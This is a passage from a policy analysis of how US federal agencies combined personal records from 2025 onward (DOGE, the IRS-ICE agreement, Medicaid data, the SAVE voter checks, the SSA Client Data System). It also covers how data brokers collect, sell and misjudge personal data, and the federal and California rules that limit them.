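Other reformers would keep the two exceptions but narrow them. EPIC wants "need to know" to cover only access that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to an employee's duty and related to the system's original purpose. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology also recommends narrowing routine use. Advocacy groups can't readily challenge routine uses today, so Robert Gellman's 2021 draft bill, in the World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud*, would let anyone file a complaint that an agency is breaking the law.

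Narrowing the exceptions would disrupt agencies less than abolishing them, but agencies would still judge their own requests, only under a reworded standard. Abolishing the exceptions would end that discretion only if Congress defined purposes tightly. Trahan's office would also accept purposes that an agency can reasonably infer from a statute, subject to a consistency test. A law requiring an agency to prevent fraud could then justify much of the sharing that routine uses justify now.

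A larger limitation is that the blueprint mainly concerns civilian agencies that run federal programs. It doesn't try to settle directly how the police, immigration authorities and intelligence agencies use data. These agencies are the most likely to select people for arrest. Tighter rules for civilian agencies would still help, because investigators often request files from them.

Trahan's office would put oversight in Congress, either in a new body or in the GAO, because a president can fire watchdogs inside the executive branch. The overseers would automatically receive logs of high-risk data use and could issue nonbinding legal opinions. The logs would reveal a transfer while someone could still object to it, instead of months later. They would be less useful if the president's party controlled Congress and chose not to act on them.

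The plan would let people recover damages for emotional and reputational harm, and let courts order agencies to delete data or stop sharing it. However, people might still lack standing, the right to bring a case at all, which Government Executive (2026) notes has been a common question in lawsuits against the administration. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution as requiring a concrete injury for standing, so Congress can't remove that requirement by amending the Privacy Act.

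## How federal files have been combined since 2025

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos." It required agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agencies "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to help agencies share and consolidate them. Agency heads had 30 days to drop internal guidance that hindered this. The order also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, such as Medicaid and food aid.

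A president can't repeal a statute by order, and this order applied only as far as the law allowed. It mainly affected barriers that agencies had created themselves. An official who wanted to refuse a request could no longer rely on agency policy and had to point to a law.

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes three waves of consolidation. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began combining federal data, agencies then shared data with immigration authorities, and checks of state voter rolls followed. Schwartz and Trujillo call the whole effort unlawful. Courts have agreed in some cases and disagreed in others, often on narrow points.

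### DOGE and the Social Security files

Trump created DOGE, a team meant to cut spending and modernize software, on his first day in office in January 2025. The businessman Elon Musk led it in practice. Its staff asked for access to the main systems of one agency after another. The Treasury's most senior career official left in January after a dispute over the payment system, and the acting head of the Social Security Administration (SSA) left in February after a similar dispute. Trump had also fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside agencies. The organizational silo failed first because the people who guarded the systems could lose their jobs.

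At the Social Security Administration, the DOGE team wanted Social Security numbers, bank details, earnings, and medical records from disability claims. The government relied on the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, arguing that DOGE members it had put on the agency's own staff needed the records to look for fraud. On the day Trump signed the order on silos, Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, blocked the team's access. She found that the agency had not explained why the team needed everyone's identifiable records. She later let the team use data without names.

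The Supreme Court voted 6–3 on June 6, 2025, to lift the block while the appeal continued. Its unsigned order did not explain how the need-to-know exception applied. In August an appeals court in Richmond also lifted limits on DOGE at the Treasury, the Education Department and the government's personnel office. That court thought it plausible that people who modernize an agency's software need administrator access to it. On this view, the broader the job an agency gives someone, the more records that person may see.

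Later disclosures showed that the SSA had little control over its data. In August 2025, its chief data officer reported that a DOGE member had made a live copy of the records of more than 300 million people. According to Joffe-Block (2025), the copy was in the agency's private cloud, where other employees could access it and identity thieves might be able to. The SSA said it knew of no breach.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told Judge Hollander's court. DOGE members had shared data through a commercial server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and the agency could not determine what they had put there. One member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to use state voter rolls to overturn election results. The agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data.

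A more serious allegation, still unproven, is that a DOGE employee stole a database covering every Social Security number. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026) reports that the group American Oversight sued the SSA in November for records of how DOGE handled the data.

### Tax addresses

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wanted the home addresses of people it hoped to deport. In April 2025 it signed an agreement with the IRS. Both agencies relied on the clause of section 6103 that lets an agency head request a named person's address for a criminal investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes the exchange:

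1. ICE sent a file on about 1.28 million people, with fields for name, address and a taxpayer or Social Security number.
2. The IRS compared the names and numbers with its own records. It accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field as a stand-in for a ZIP code.
3. The IRS sent ICE the last known addresses of 47,289 people, or 3.7% of those on the list. For 42,695 of them it had relied on the name and number alone.
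4. A single ICE employee received the results.

In February 2026 the IRS admitted that, for some people, ICE had filled in the address field with "Unknown Address" or left out the street. The IRS estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the disclosures, or at most about 2,400 people.

The method was sound as record linkage, since a matching name and Social Security number usually identify the right person. The law requires an address for a different reason, to keep investigators from using the IRS to locate people they cannot find.

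In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), ordered the IRS to stop sharing taxpayer information except in strict compliance with section 6103. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order on September 8, 2026. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". She called the government's complaint that the ruling hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

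The IRS broke two requirements in this procedure. It did not make ICE supply a real address, and it gave the results to someone who was not "personally and directly engaged" in each investigation.

A different panel of the D.C. Circuit had ruled in February 2026 that the agreement itself was probably lawful. It found nothing in the text of section 6103 that forbids large-scale requests. ICE could therefore ask again for hundreds of thousands of addresses if it supplied a real address for each person and named the investigators. It might get the older addresses it must supply from other agencies or data brokers, so access to one set of records can help it gain access to another.

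In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying or using the addresses that ICE already had. The government appealed, and an appeals court scheduled the argument for October 7. The D.C. Circuit also warned the IRS that it was "on notice twice over", as FedScoop reports, and that officials who willfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties. At $1,000 per unlawful disclosure, the government could owe up to $47 million if every disclosure were unlawful and every affected person sued, but people who fear deportation are unlikely to sue.

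The best-known figure on tax filing is an April 2025 forecast by the Budget Lab at Yale. It projected that the agreement could cost the government about $313 billion over ten years because immigrants without legal status would stop filing or work off the books. The forecast depends on assumptions about how many people would stop, and the courts' limits on the sharing may have changed their behavior since.

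### Medicaid and food aid

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The federal agency that oversees it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), had a policy of not sharing patients' data for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a policy since at least 2013 of not using such data. CMS began sharing the data in June 2025. In July the agencies signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to a CMS data repository, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

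ICE mainly wanted current addresses of people in the country unlawfully. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *CA v. HHS* (2025), found that CMS appeared to have given ICE access to all its information on every Medicaid patient, including citizens. No technical barrier limited ICE to the few fields it needed about the people it was looking for.

Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of the states' data because the agencies had reversed their policies without explaining why. The agencies could repair this procedural defect, and in November they published their reasons and a new policy. According to the HIPAA Journal, health officials argued that the data would help officers find people and keep federal money from paying for benefits for those in the country unlawfully.

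The government also relied on section 290(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which requires agencies to give immigration authorities information about the identity and location of noncitizens. Chhabria accepted that argument for basic facts. His December 2025 order in *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, granted the states' request only in part. The order allows the sharing of citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*. It bars the sharing of diagnoses and other data because the new policies did not make clear what else ICE would get or why ICE needed it.

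In March 2026 the states told the judge that the government seemed to have also given ICE data on citizens and green card holders, according to Law360's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reports that court filings in July confirmed an improper transfer of data on millions of people. ICE then passed the data to Palantir, the data analytics company whose software German police also use.

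Chhabria has since told the government and 22 states to agree on the scope of his injunction. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he was unsure how it should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. It is hard to measure whether the data sharing drove eligible people away from Medicaid, because enrollment was also changing for other reasons, including a 2025 law that tightened eligibility.

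The states hold the records on food aid, so in May 2025 the Department of Agriculture told them to hand over the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received it since January 2020. The department cited the order on silos and its duty to check the program for fraud. More than half the states complied. Others sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the department from cutting off their funds, finding that the food aid statute probably forbade the wider uses the department had announced.

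In December 2025 the agriculture secretary said that data from the states that complied showed 186,000 dead people receiving benefits and about 500,000 people receiving them twice. The department did not publish the underlying data with these claims. Some of the cases could be wrong matches or deaths that a state had not yet processed.

### Voter rolls and the citizenship database

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. For nearly 40 years, agencies usually used SAVE to look up one person at a time in immigration records, using an immigration number. In March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to help states check voters' citizenship, and in May DHS launched a version of SAVE that also searches Social Security records and accepts long lists of names.

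The D.C. Circuit describes the new version in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). An election office uploads voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, and DHS sends them to the SSA. The SSA reports whether each detail matches its records, and whether those records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. DHS then sends the election office a result. If the system can't confirm that someone is a citizen, the office must ask that person for proof.

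If the election office had only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number, the SSA gives DHS all nine to keep in its records. The full number makes the voter much easier to find in other files.

In *LWV v. DHS* (2025), a complaint filed that September, the League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs accused the agencies of consolidating records in secret and without the legally required notice. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to intervene because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but on June 22, 2026 she ruled for them on all their claims. EPIC, one of the plaintiffs, says in its statement *Federal Judge Shuts Down Trump-Vance Voter Purge Database* (2026) that she ordered the government to end the system and disentangle the data. The D.C. Circuit refused on September 4 to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised some of its central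 arguments only after losing.

On September 25 the Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), let the modified system run again during the appeal. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 law, 8 U.S.C. 1373, under which, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no official or agency may restrict others from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The majority reasoned that this law probably prevails over the privacy laws, because officials would otherwise have to break one or the other.

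Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law stops officials from withholding information on their own initiative but leaves other statutes in force. She reasoned that the law covers only restrictions imposed by entities, officials, persons and agencies, not those Congress imposes by statute. The majority called this distinction illusory because an official who refuses a request by invoking a privacy law is still restricting disclosure. Stella (2026) reports in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* that the dissenters also accused the majority of ignoring real harm to voters.

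The ruling is provisional, but its reasoning applies well beyond voter rolls. If the ruling stands, neither the Privacy Act nor the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule will keep citizenship information from DHS. The 1996 law mentions only citizenship and immigration status, so it gives much less support for sharing earnings or diagnoses.

DHS has also used its link to the SSA for other purposes. Knutson (2026), in *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court*, reports that DHS reactivated the link to investigate possible illegal voting while Sooknanan's ruling was in force. The government argued that these searches were separate from SAVE and so did not violate the ruling. A whistleblower alleged that agents had typed people's Social Security numbers and other details into state websites to open their voter files. The government's notice did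 not confirm this allegation.

SAVE's errors come partly from old data. One plaintiff, a naturalized citizen in Louisiana, showed that Social Security records still did not list her as a citizen. In October 2025, Texas announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver's license agency. One county's short list is a weak basis for estimating the statewide share. A flagged voter who misses the letter asking for proof of citizenship, or can't quickly find a passport or birth certificate, may lose her registration.

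The Justice Department has separately demanded full voter lists from the states. ArcaMax reports that Indiana sent everything requested, while Rhode Island offered the file it sells to the public for $25. The department sued six states in September 2025 and more in December. Federal judges dismissed the suits against California, Oregon and Michigan in early 2026. Common Cause (2026), a voting rights group, alleges in its own lawsuit that the department plans to judge voters' eligibility itself and force states to remove people from the rolls, and that no statute authorizes this.

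A second presidential order on elections, issued March 31, 2026, directs DHS to compile "State Citizenship Lists" of adult citizens living in each state, using data that EPIC says agencies now hold separately for security and privacy reasons. States need not use the lists, as an August 2026 Supreme Court opinion notes, and DHS may create them only as far as the law allows.

### The Client Data System

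The newest merger joins files inside a single agency. On October 30, 2026, the SSA announced the Client Data System, which combines the data the agency already keeps on everyone who has ever received a Social Security number. It does not pool data from other agencies (Gibson 2026, *Without the person's consent*).

A record may include:

- parents' names, place of birth, citizenship, address, phone number and email address
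- yearly earnings, benefit payments and the people who manage them for the beneficiary
- the spouse's Social Security number, the dates of a marriage and the reason it ended
- disability accommodations and certain veterans' disability ratings
- notes that staff write after talking to the person
- "high-risk" and other warnings.

The SSA says these are examples, not a complete list. Its existing guidance links "high-risk" alerts to threats of suicide or violence, but Percival (2026) notes in *What Social Security’s new system Means for your personal information* that the new announcement does not define the warnings. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether more employees will be able to see the data, or whether the system replaces an older shared database that the SSA described in 2007.

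The agency says this would improve service by giving staff "one main location to view information concerning the customer", which would keep facts consistent across systems and speed up claims. That would help people who now have to correct the same address in several places.

The system's routine uses, which the SSA scheduled to take effect 30 days after the announcement, allow the agency to share records outside the SSA. Routine Use 17 allows it to give records to DHS on request "to identify and locate aliens in the United States". This routine use cites section 290(b), the provision that supported the Medicaid transfers.

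Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected on November 30. They argued that DHS could use the data of anyone with a Social Security number, even people who have never dealt with the immigration system. They asked the SSA to withdraw the provision or limit it to the identity and location of a specific noncitizen whom the U.S. attorney general or the homeland security secretary asks about. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Opposess Trump Administration’s Plan* (2026) bases the objection on the Privacy Act and warns of risks to national security.

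The SSA received only 28 comments on a system that covers nearly the whole population.

Joyce Hadley would have a record in the system even if she has never claimed a benefit. Her wages reach the SSA as tax information, so section 6103 should still restrict who else can see them. Her address, her marriage and a clerk's notes on her calls have weaker protection. DHS could now get all three with one request, whereas before someone would have had to collect them from several systems.

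The Social Security Administration has also widened access to older files. Its *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* added routine uses to the master files of Social Security number holders, which the agency had last revised in February 2025.

### Palantir and AI tools

In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help decide whom to deport first and to track who has left the country. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person, and scores how likely their address is to be current, according to a user guide that 404 Media reported on in January 2026. Its data sources include the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid. Officers can use the map to find neighborhoods with many targets, which is harder to do from a list of names.

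Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans and says its customers control their own data. The filings on Medicaid show that Palantir received data that ICE should not have had. They don't show what its software did with the records, or that the records reached other agencies through Palantir.

Language models have a smaller documented role. DHS's public inventory of its AI uses includes a Palantir service in which models summarize and translate tips that people send to ICE. The IRS exchange and SAVE mainly compared names, numbers and dates. Federal computers could already do this in 1977, when HEW matched welfare rolls against the federal payroll. The main change in 2025 was that agencies got permission to combine the files. Better AI could make the combined files more useful, for example by searching clerks' notes that nobody had time to read.

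### Fraud and savings

The fraud the government cites is real. The GAO estimated that federal agencies made about $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024, a figure that includes honest mistakes and payments with missing paperwork. Better matching can prevent some improper payments. In a five-month test, the Treasury checked payments against Social Security's complete death records, and it reported in January 2025 that it had prevented or recovered $31 million. Congress had authorized that match in December 2020, more than four years before the order on silos.

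No official auditor appears to have confirmed savings from the data sharing that began in 2025. DOGE claimed more than $200 billion in total savings, but that figure included canceled contracts, grants and leases as well as staff cuts, without separating out any savings from combining records. Musk also publicized Social Security's files on millions of people over 100 who were not marked as dead. The agency's inspector general had examined such records in 2023 and found that, of 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded date of death, only about 44,000 were receiving payments, and some of them were surely alive.

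These figures weaken the argument that the savings justified moving data before anyone had reviewed the transfers. They don't settle whether combining records would save money, because audits take time and agencies have released little data.

### Which barriers held

| Case | What gave way | What held |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE at the SSA | Officials' control over access, then the need-to-know limit | A court order, for 11 weeks |
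| Tax addresses | The IRS's own checking of requests | Section 6103, after 47,289 disclosures |
| Medicaid | Agency policies, and technical access that exposed every patient | A court's limit to six items, which ICE's data exceeded |
| Food aid | The separation of state and federal files, in states that complied | The program's statute and the refusal of other states |
| Voter checks | The Social Security Act's confidentiality rule, for now | States' control of their own lists, in part |
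| Client Data System | Separation between the SSA's own systems | Separation from other agencies' files, unless a routine use allows disclosure |

The strongest legal barriers specified who could receive which facts. Section 6103 set precise requirements that judges could enforce, such as including the taxpayer's address in a request, whereas the need-to-know exception left them to argue over what a job requires. Even detailed wording does not help if the Supreme Court finds that another statute overrides it.

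Records under separate control were also better protected. A president can replace the head of the SSA in a day but cannot dismiss a governor, so the Justice Department and the Department of Agriculture had to ask states for their records, sue, or threaten to withhold money. These steps were public and gave states time to go to court before losing their data.

When federal agencies shared data with each other, the courts mostly acted after the transfer. ICE had held addresses from tax records for about six months when the Massachusetts judge barred it from using them, and the Medicaid filings revealed an improper transfer only after the data had reached a contractor. A judge can forbid an agency to use a copied file, but the people whose records are in the file have to trust the agency to obey.

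## Data brokers and the limits on what they sell

Federal agencies need a statute, a published notice or some other exception to share Joyce Hadley's records with one another, but companies usually don't. A data broker is a company that collects and sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The United States has no general law on what brokers may sell. The limits come from settlements with individual companies, national security measures and a few state laws.

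### One location, from the app to the buyer

Suppose Joyce checks a free weather app while her bus waits beside a demonstration. Her phone's location can reach a stranger in five steps:

1. Code that an advertising company supplied to the app reads the phone's advertising ID and, if Joyce has turned on location sharing, its coordinates.
2. The code sends this to an advertising exchange in a "bid request", which also gives the time and the name of the app.
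3. The exchange passes the request to potentially dozens of bidders, who have a fraction of a second to offer a price for showing Joyce an ad.
4. The winner shows its ad and pays. The app's owner gets what is left after the exchange and other intermediaries take their shares.
5. A data broker that bid and lost pays nothing, but keeps the request and sells the data in it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused a Georgia broker of the last step. According to the FTC's January 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, the company estimated that about 60% of its consumer data from 2018 to mid-2020 came from auctions. In that period it collected more than 2 billion advertising IDs, hundreds of millions of them with locations. Mobilewalla settled, so no court tested the allegations.

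App owners have a reason to send the location. FTC staff explained in a blog post about the case that buyers have long pushed app owners to share more data in return for better prices.

Brokers also buy from app makers and from one another. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc* describes a company that claimed to process 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. The company got all of these signals from suppliers, which may themselves have bought the data. European journalists obtained 13 billion location records from brokers, who offered free samples to attract subscribers. One dataset came from about 40,000 apps, according to *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (2025). The journalists found several sellers through Datarade, a Berlin marketplace that introduces buyers to brokers but does not handle the data.

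Contracts along this chain are supposed to limit what each company does with the data. The exchanges' terms barred Mobilewalla from keeping bid requests from auctions it lost and from using any of the data for anything but advertising. Exchanges have few technical means of enforcing such terms, because each bidder must receive the data before it can bid.

Mobilewalla's contracts with its suppliers typically contained only vague assurances that the sale was legal. Some suppliers got data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically checked three to five of them, once, to see whether they told users about the sharing. When a prospective client wanted specific consent from American users, an employee replied, "This deal is dead." One of Gravy's suppliers asked people for their location with the message "Let's get you some cash", and said only that it would show them nearby stores and offers.

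The records were useful long after the auctions. Mobilewalla drew boundaries on a map around the sites of past protests and rallies and listed the phones that had been there. For some sites, including polling places and state capitols, it often worked out people's home addresses from where their phones spent the evening. It also advertised that it could tell whether someone had attended a political rally in the past five years. In June 2020 it published a report on people who had protested the killing of George Floyd, estimating their race partly from which churches or temples their phones had visited. The report contained only totals, but Mobilewalla needed records of individual phones to produce them.

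### Products and prices

Brokers sell four main kinds of product.

| Product | What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Individual facts, such as an advertising ID with coordinates and a time | Gravy's coordinates, precise to about a meter |
| Audience segments | A list of people or devices that supposedly share a trait | Gravy's "Likely Republican Voter", for phones seen at Republican events |
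| Identity matching | Links between identifiers, which identity graphs store | Phone numbers with the advertising IDs of the same people, which Mobilewalla bought |
| Risk scores | An estimate of how likely someone is to default, commit fraud or make an insurance claim | Driving scores that insurers use to set prices |

Gravy Analytics offered more than 1,100 audience segments. A customer could also start with one phone and ask for every segment it belonged to. In the FTC's example, one device was in the segments for Gen X, blue-collar workers, ATM visitors, parents of teenagers, golf enthusiasts and people interested in Medicare. This would be more useful than a list of golf enthusiasts to someone who wants to know about a particular person.

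Risk scores can draw on data that people don't know they are providing. General Motors collected records of hard braking and late-night driving from its customers' cars, which reached insurers through the brokers LexisNexis and Verisk. The FTC has since banned the company for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies.

The best evidence on prices comes from *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel* (Sherman et al., 2023). The researchers asked 12 American brokers for data on people in the armed forces and bought thousands of records from three of them, paying $0.12 to $0.32 per person. At these prices, data on 10,000 people would cost $1,200 to $3,200. The Washington Times (2023) reported that some advertisements suggested a price of one cent per person for much larger orders. The records the researchers could get included health, financial and religious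 information with names attached.

Five of the 12 brokers, including all three that made a sale, had no checks beyond asking for payment details. One wanted to verify the buyers' identity by phone, then dropped the requirement when the buyers agreed to pay by wire transfer. Others were more careful. One refused to sell location data around military bases, schools, hospitals and abortion clinics, and another asked for proof that the buyers' plans were not "illegal or nefarious". Buyers turned away by one broker can still try others.

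Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the market. In a 2014 study, the FTC found that nine brokers had earned about $426 million in 2012 from the products it examined. Marketing data brought in $196 million and risk products $178 million, and most of the rest came from websites that let people look each other up. Market research firms now publish estimates in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but they define the business much more broadly. A paper from the German Bundestag cites one such estimate, in which North America accounts for more than 40% of the market.

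California's official register of brokers is a firmer measure. It grew from 459 companies in spring 2025 to more than 575 by February 2026, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*, and to more than 650 by October. Some of this growth came from existing brokers that registered because enforcement became stricter.

### Voter files

Among political data firms, L2 sells to campaigns of any party, TargetSmart serves Democrats, and Data Trust serves Republicans. Such firms start with public voter lists from states and counties, put them in one format, and use change-of-address records to follow people who move. They add phone numbers and commercial data, such as estimated income and home ownership, using the same kind of record linkage as the Census Bureau. Finally, they use surveys and past results to score each voter's likely turnout and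 views.

Joyce's entry would begin with her county file, which already lists her party. Commercial data matter more in the roughly 20 states that do not register voters by party, because firms there have to guess each voter's party. In 2018 the Pew Research Center compared five commercial voter files with the answers that about 4,000 members of its survey panel had given about themselves. Each firm found between 50% and 79% of the panel, and on average the firms classified about two-thirds of people's party leanings correctly. In the earlier example with two messages, tailoring would only break even at that accuracy.

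Many states limit the use of voter files to political, research or government purposes. This purpose limitation still leaves campaigns free to combine the files with any commercial data they can buy.

### How often brokers are wrong

Brokers' guesses about people are often poor. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, ran three field tests on more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers. The profiles were between 0% and 77% better than random selection at finding people with a given trait. If 20% of the population has the trait, a 77% improvement means that about 35% of the people on the list have it, so most still do not. For one target group, brokers identified the right people 24.4% of the time, compared with 26.5% for random selection.

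Data brokers often got even a man's gender right only about half the time, according to *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew*, MIT IDE's summary of the research. Their data was usually not worth the extra cost unless the advertising space was expensive.

Giridhari Venkatadri and colleagues used Facebook to audit a different set of brokers in 2019. Facebook had let advertisers target users by data from outside brokers until 2018. The researchers showed 183 American volunteers ads targeted by particular broker attributes, then asked whether the attributes fit. At least 40% of the attributes were "not at all accurate", and financial details were often wrong too. Brokers had some information on more than 90% of American Facebook accounts, so their coverage was much better than their accuracy.

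Accuracy also depends on whom the profile describes. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, combined five field tests of 15 brokers and found that better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and that their profiles were more likely to be right. The researchers link this to the time people spend online and the number of devices they own. A bus driver is therefore more likely than a lawyer to have a wrong profile, or none.

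Better sources than brokers' segments are often available. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker studied advertisers trying to reach people who choose computer systems for their employers. Targeting by demographic data that a publisher had collected itself, or by the subject of the web page, worked better than targeting by brokers' segments.

Such errors remove most of the small benefit of tailoring persuasion. A segment that gets gender right half the time is no better than guessing. For selection, a segment at the top of the range that Neumann and colleagues found roughly doubles the odds that a person has the trait. Each source in the earlier example of an agency's search raised the odds 90-fold.

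These audits tested guesses about age, gender, income and interests, not raw records, which can be far more revealing because they don't depend on a guess about the person. A location record can show that a phone was in the square, even if the list of "political activists" that a broker builds from such records is mostly wrong. The European journalists found the home addresses of five current or former EU employees using only the free samples. A group in the United States used phone location data to identify a Catholic priest who visited gay venues, and he had to resign.

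Wrong labels do the most damage in risk products, because buyers use them to make decisions about individuals rather than large groups. The credit reporting company TransUnion sold an alert that compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of the alert. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court let 1,853 people sue for damages over false alerts that had gone to other businesses, but not another 6,332 whose false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

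Ramirez could invoke the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which applies to companies that sell reports used in decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. These companies may sell only to buyers with a permitted purpose, must take reasonable steps to be accurate, and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. People whom a marketing broker wrongly labels as gamblers or as seriously ill generally have no such rights under federal law, and they seldom learn of the label.

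### Federal limits on sales

Congress has given the FTC only a narrow statute on data brokers, a 2024 law that bars them from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, or to entities those countries control. The FTC relies on its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices to police most other sales. In 2024 and early 2025 it reached settlements with X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla over location data. It sued a fifth company, Kochava, in 2022 and settled in May 2026. According to Willkie (2026), the settlement bars Kochava from selling data on sensitive places, such as clinics and churches, unless a person has expressly consented and the data are used to provide something the person asked for. Kochava must also assess its suppliers, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). The company neither admitted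 nor denied the allegations.

The FTC's order against Mobilewalla also limits data collection. The company may now collect data from advertising auctions only to take part in them, and the FTC said the case was the first in which it had alleged that collecting such data for other purposes was unfair.

Each order binds only the company that signed it, and California's register lists more than 650 brokers. The orders also focus on a list of sensitive places. X-Mode's order bans the sale of location data for clinics, but for political demonstrations it only requires procedures to stop customers from linking the data to them. X-Mode's successor company told MediaPost that X-Mode's contracts already forbade customers to link its data to health care sites, and that the settlement would require no significant changes (*FTC Prohibits Data Broker From Selling Sensitive Location Information*). Orders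 about sales also do not protect data from theft. Gravy reportedly suffered a breach days before its order became final.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried a broader approach, proposing to treat brokers that sell data on income, credit history or debts as consumer reporting agencies, whatever the buyer wanted the data for. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 would then have restricted who could buy the data and given people a right to correct them. The proposal would also have restricted sales of the names, addresses and Social Security numbers at the top of credit files, which many brokers use to match records. Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, calling it unnecessary at that time.

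The rule with the clearest limits protects national security. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has prohibited the sale of Americans' sensitive data in bulk to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or to people and companies under their control. The rule defines bulk by counting over 12 months:

- human genomic data on more than 100 people
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people
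- precise locations of more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial data on more than 10,000 people
- linked identifiers, such as names with advertising IDs, of more than 100,000 people.

The prohibition applies even if names are removed or the data is encrypted. If a broker markets data as linked to government or military staff, the prohibition applies even when the data covers only one person.

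Sherman et al. had shown why such a rule seemed necessary. They contacted their three sellers again from an internet address ending in ".asia", through a server in Singapore, and all three sold them data. Singapore isn't on the list, so such a sale could still be lawful if the broker's contract forbade the buyer to pass the data on to a listed country and the broker reported any violation it learned of. The Justice Department's rule blocks direct sales but relies on the kind of contract that failed to restrain Mobilewalla to prevent indirect ones. It doesn't restrict sales to American buyers, including government agencies.

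A 2022 law lets federal judges demand that brokers stop selling their addresses, a right Joyce does not have under federal law. Congress passed the law after a man found Judge Esther Salas's address online, went to her home and killed her son.

### California's single request

Four states, California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont, require brokers to register. Registration lets people see who is in the business, but on its own it doesn't restrict sales. California had also given people the right to have companies delete their data, but until a new system began, people had to find each broker and ask. In their latest reports before that change, nearly 150 of about 570 registered brokers said they had received no requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

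California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents ask data brokers to delete their data with one request instead of hundreds. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1. Users prove that they live in California and enter details such as their name, email address and phone number. The platform hashes these details, and each broker looks for the same hashes in its own records. Brokers must delete the matching data within 45 days and check for new requests at least every 45 days.

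More than 550,000 Californians, about 1.6% of the roughly 35 million who are online, had signed up for DROP by the beginning of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). CalPrivacy reported that at least one broker had deleted data on 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data on 70%. These deletion figures come from the brokers' own reports, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. The Markup has asked readers to help test whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

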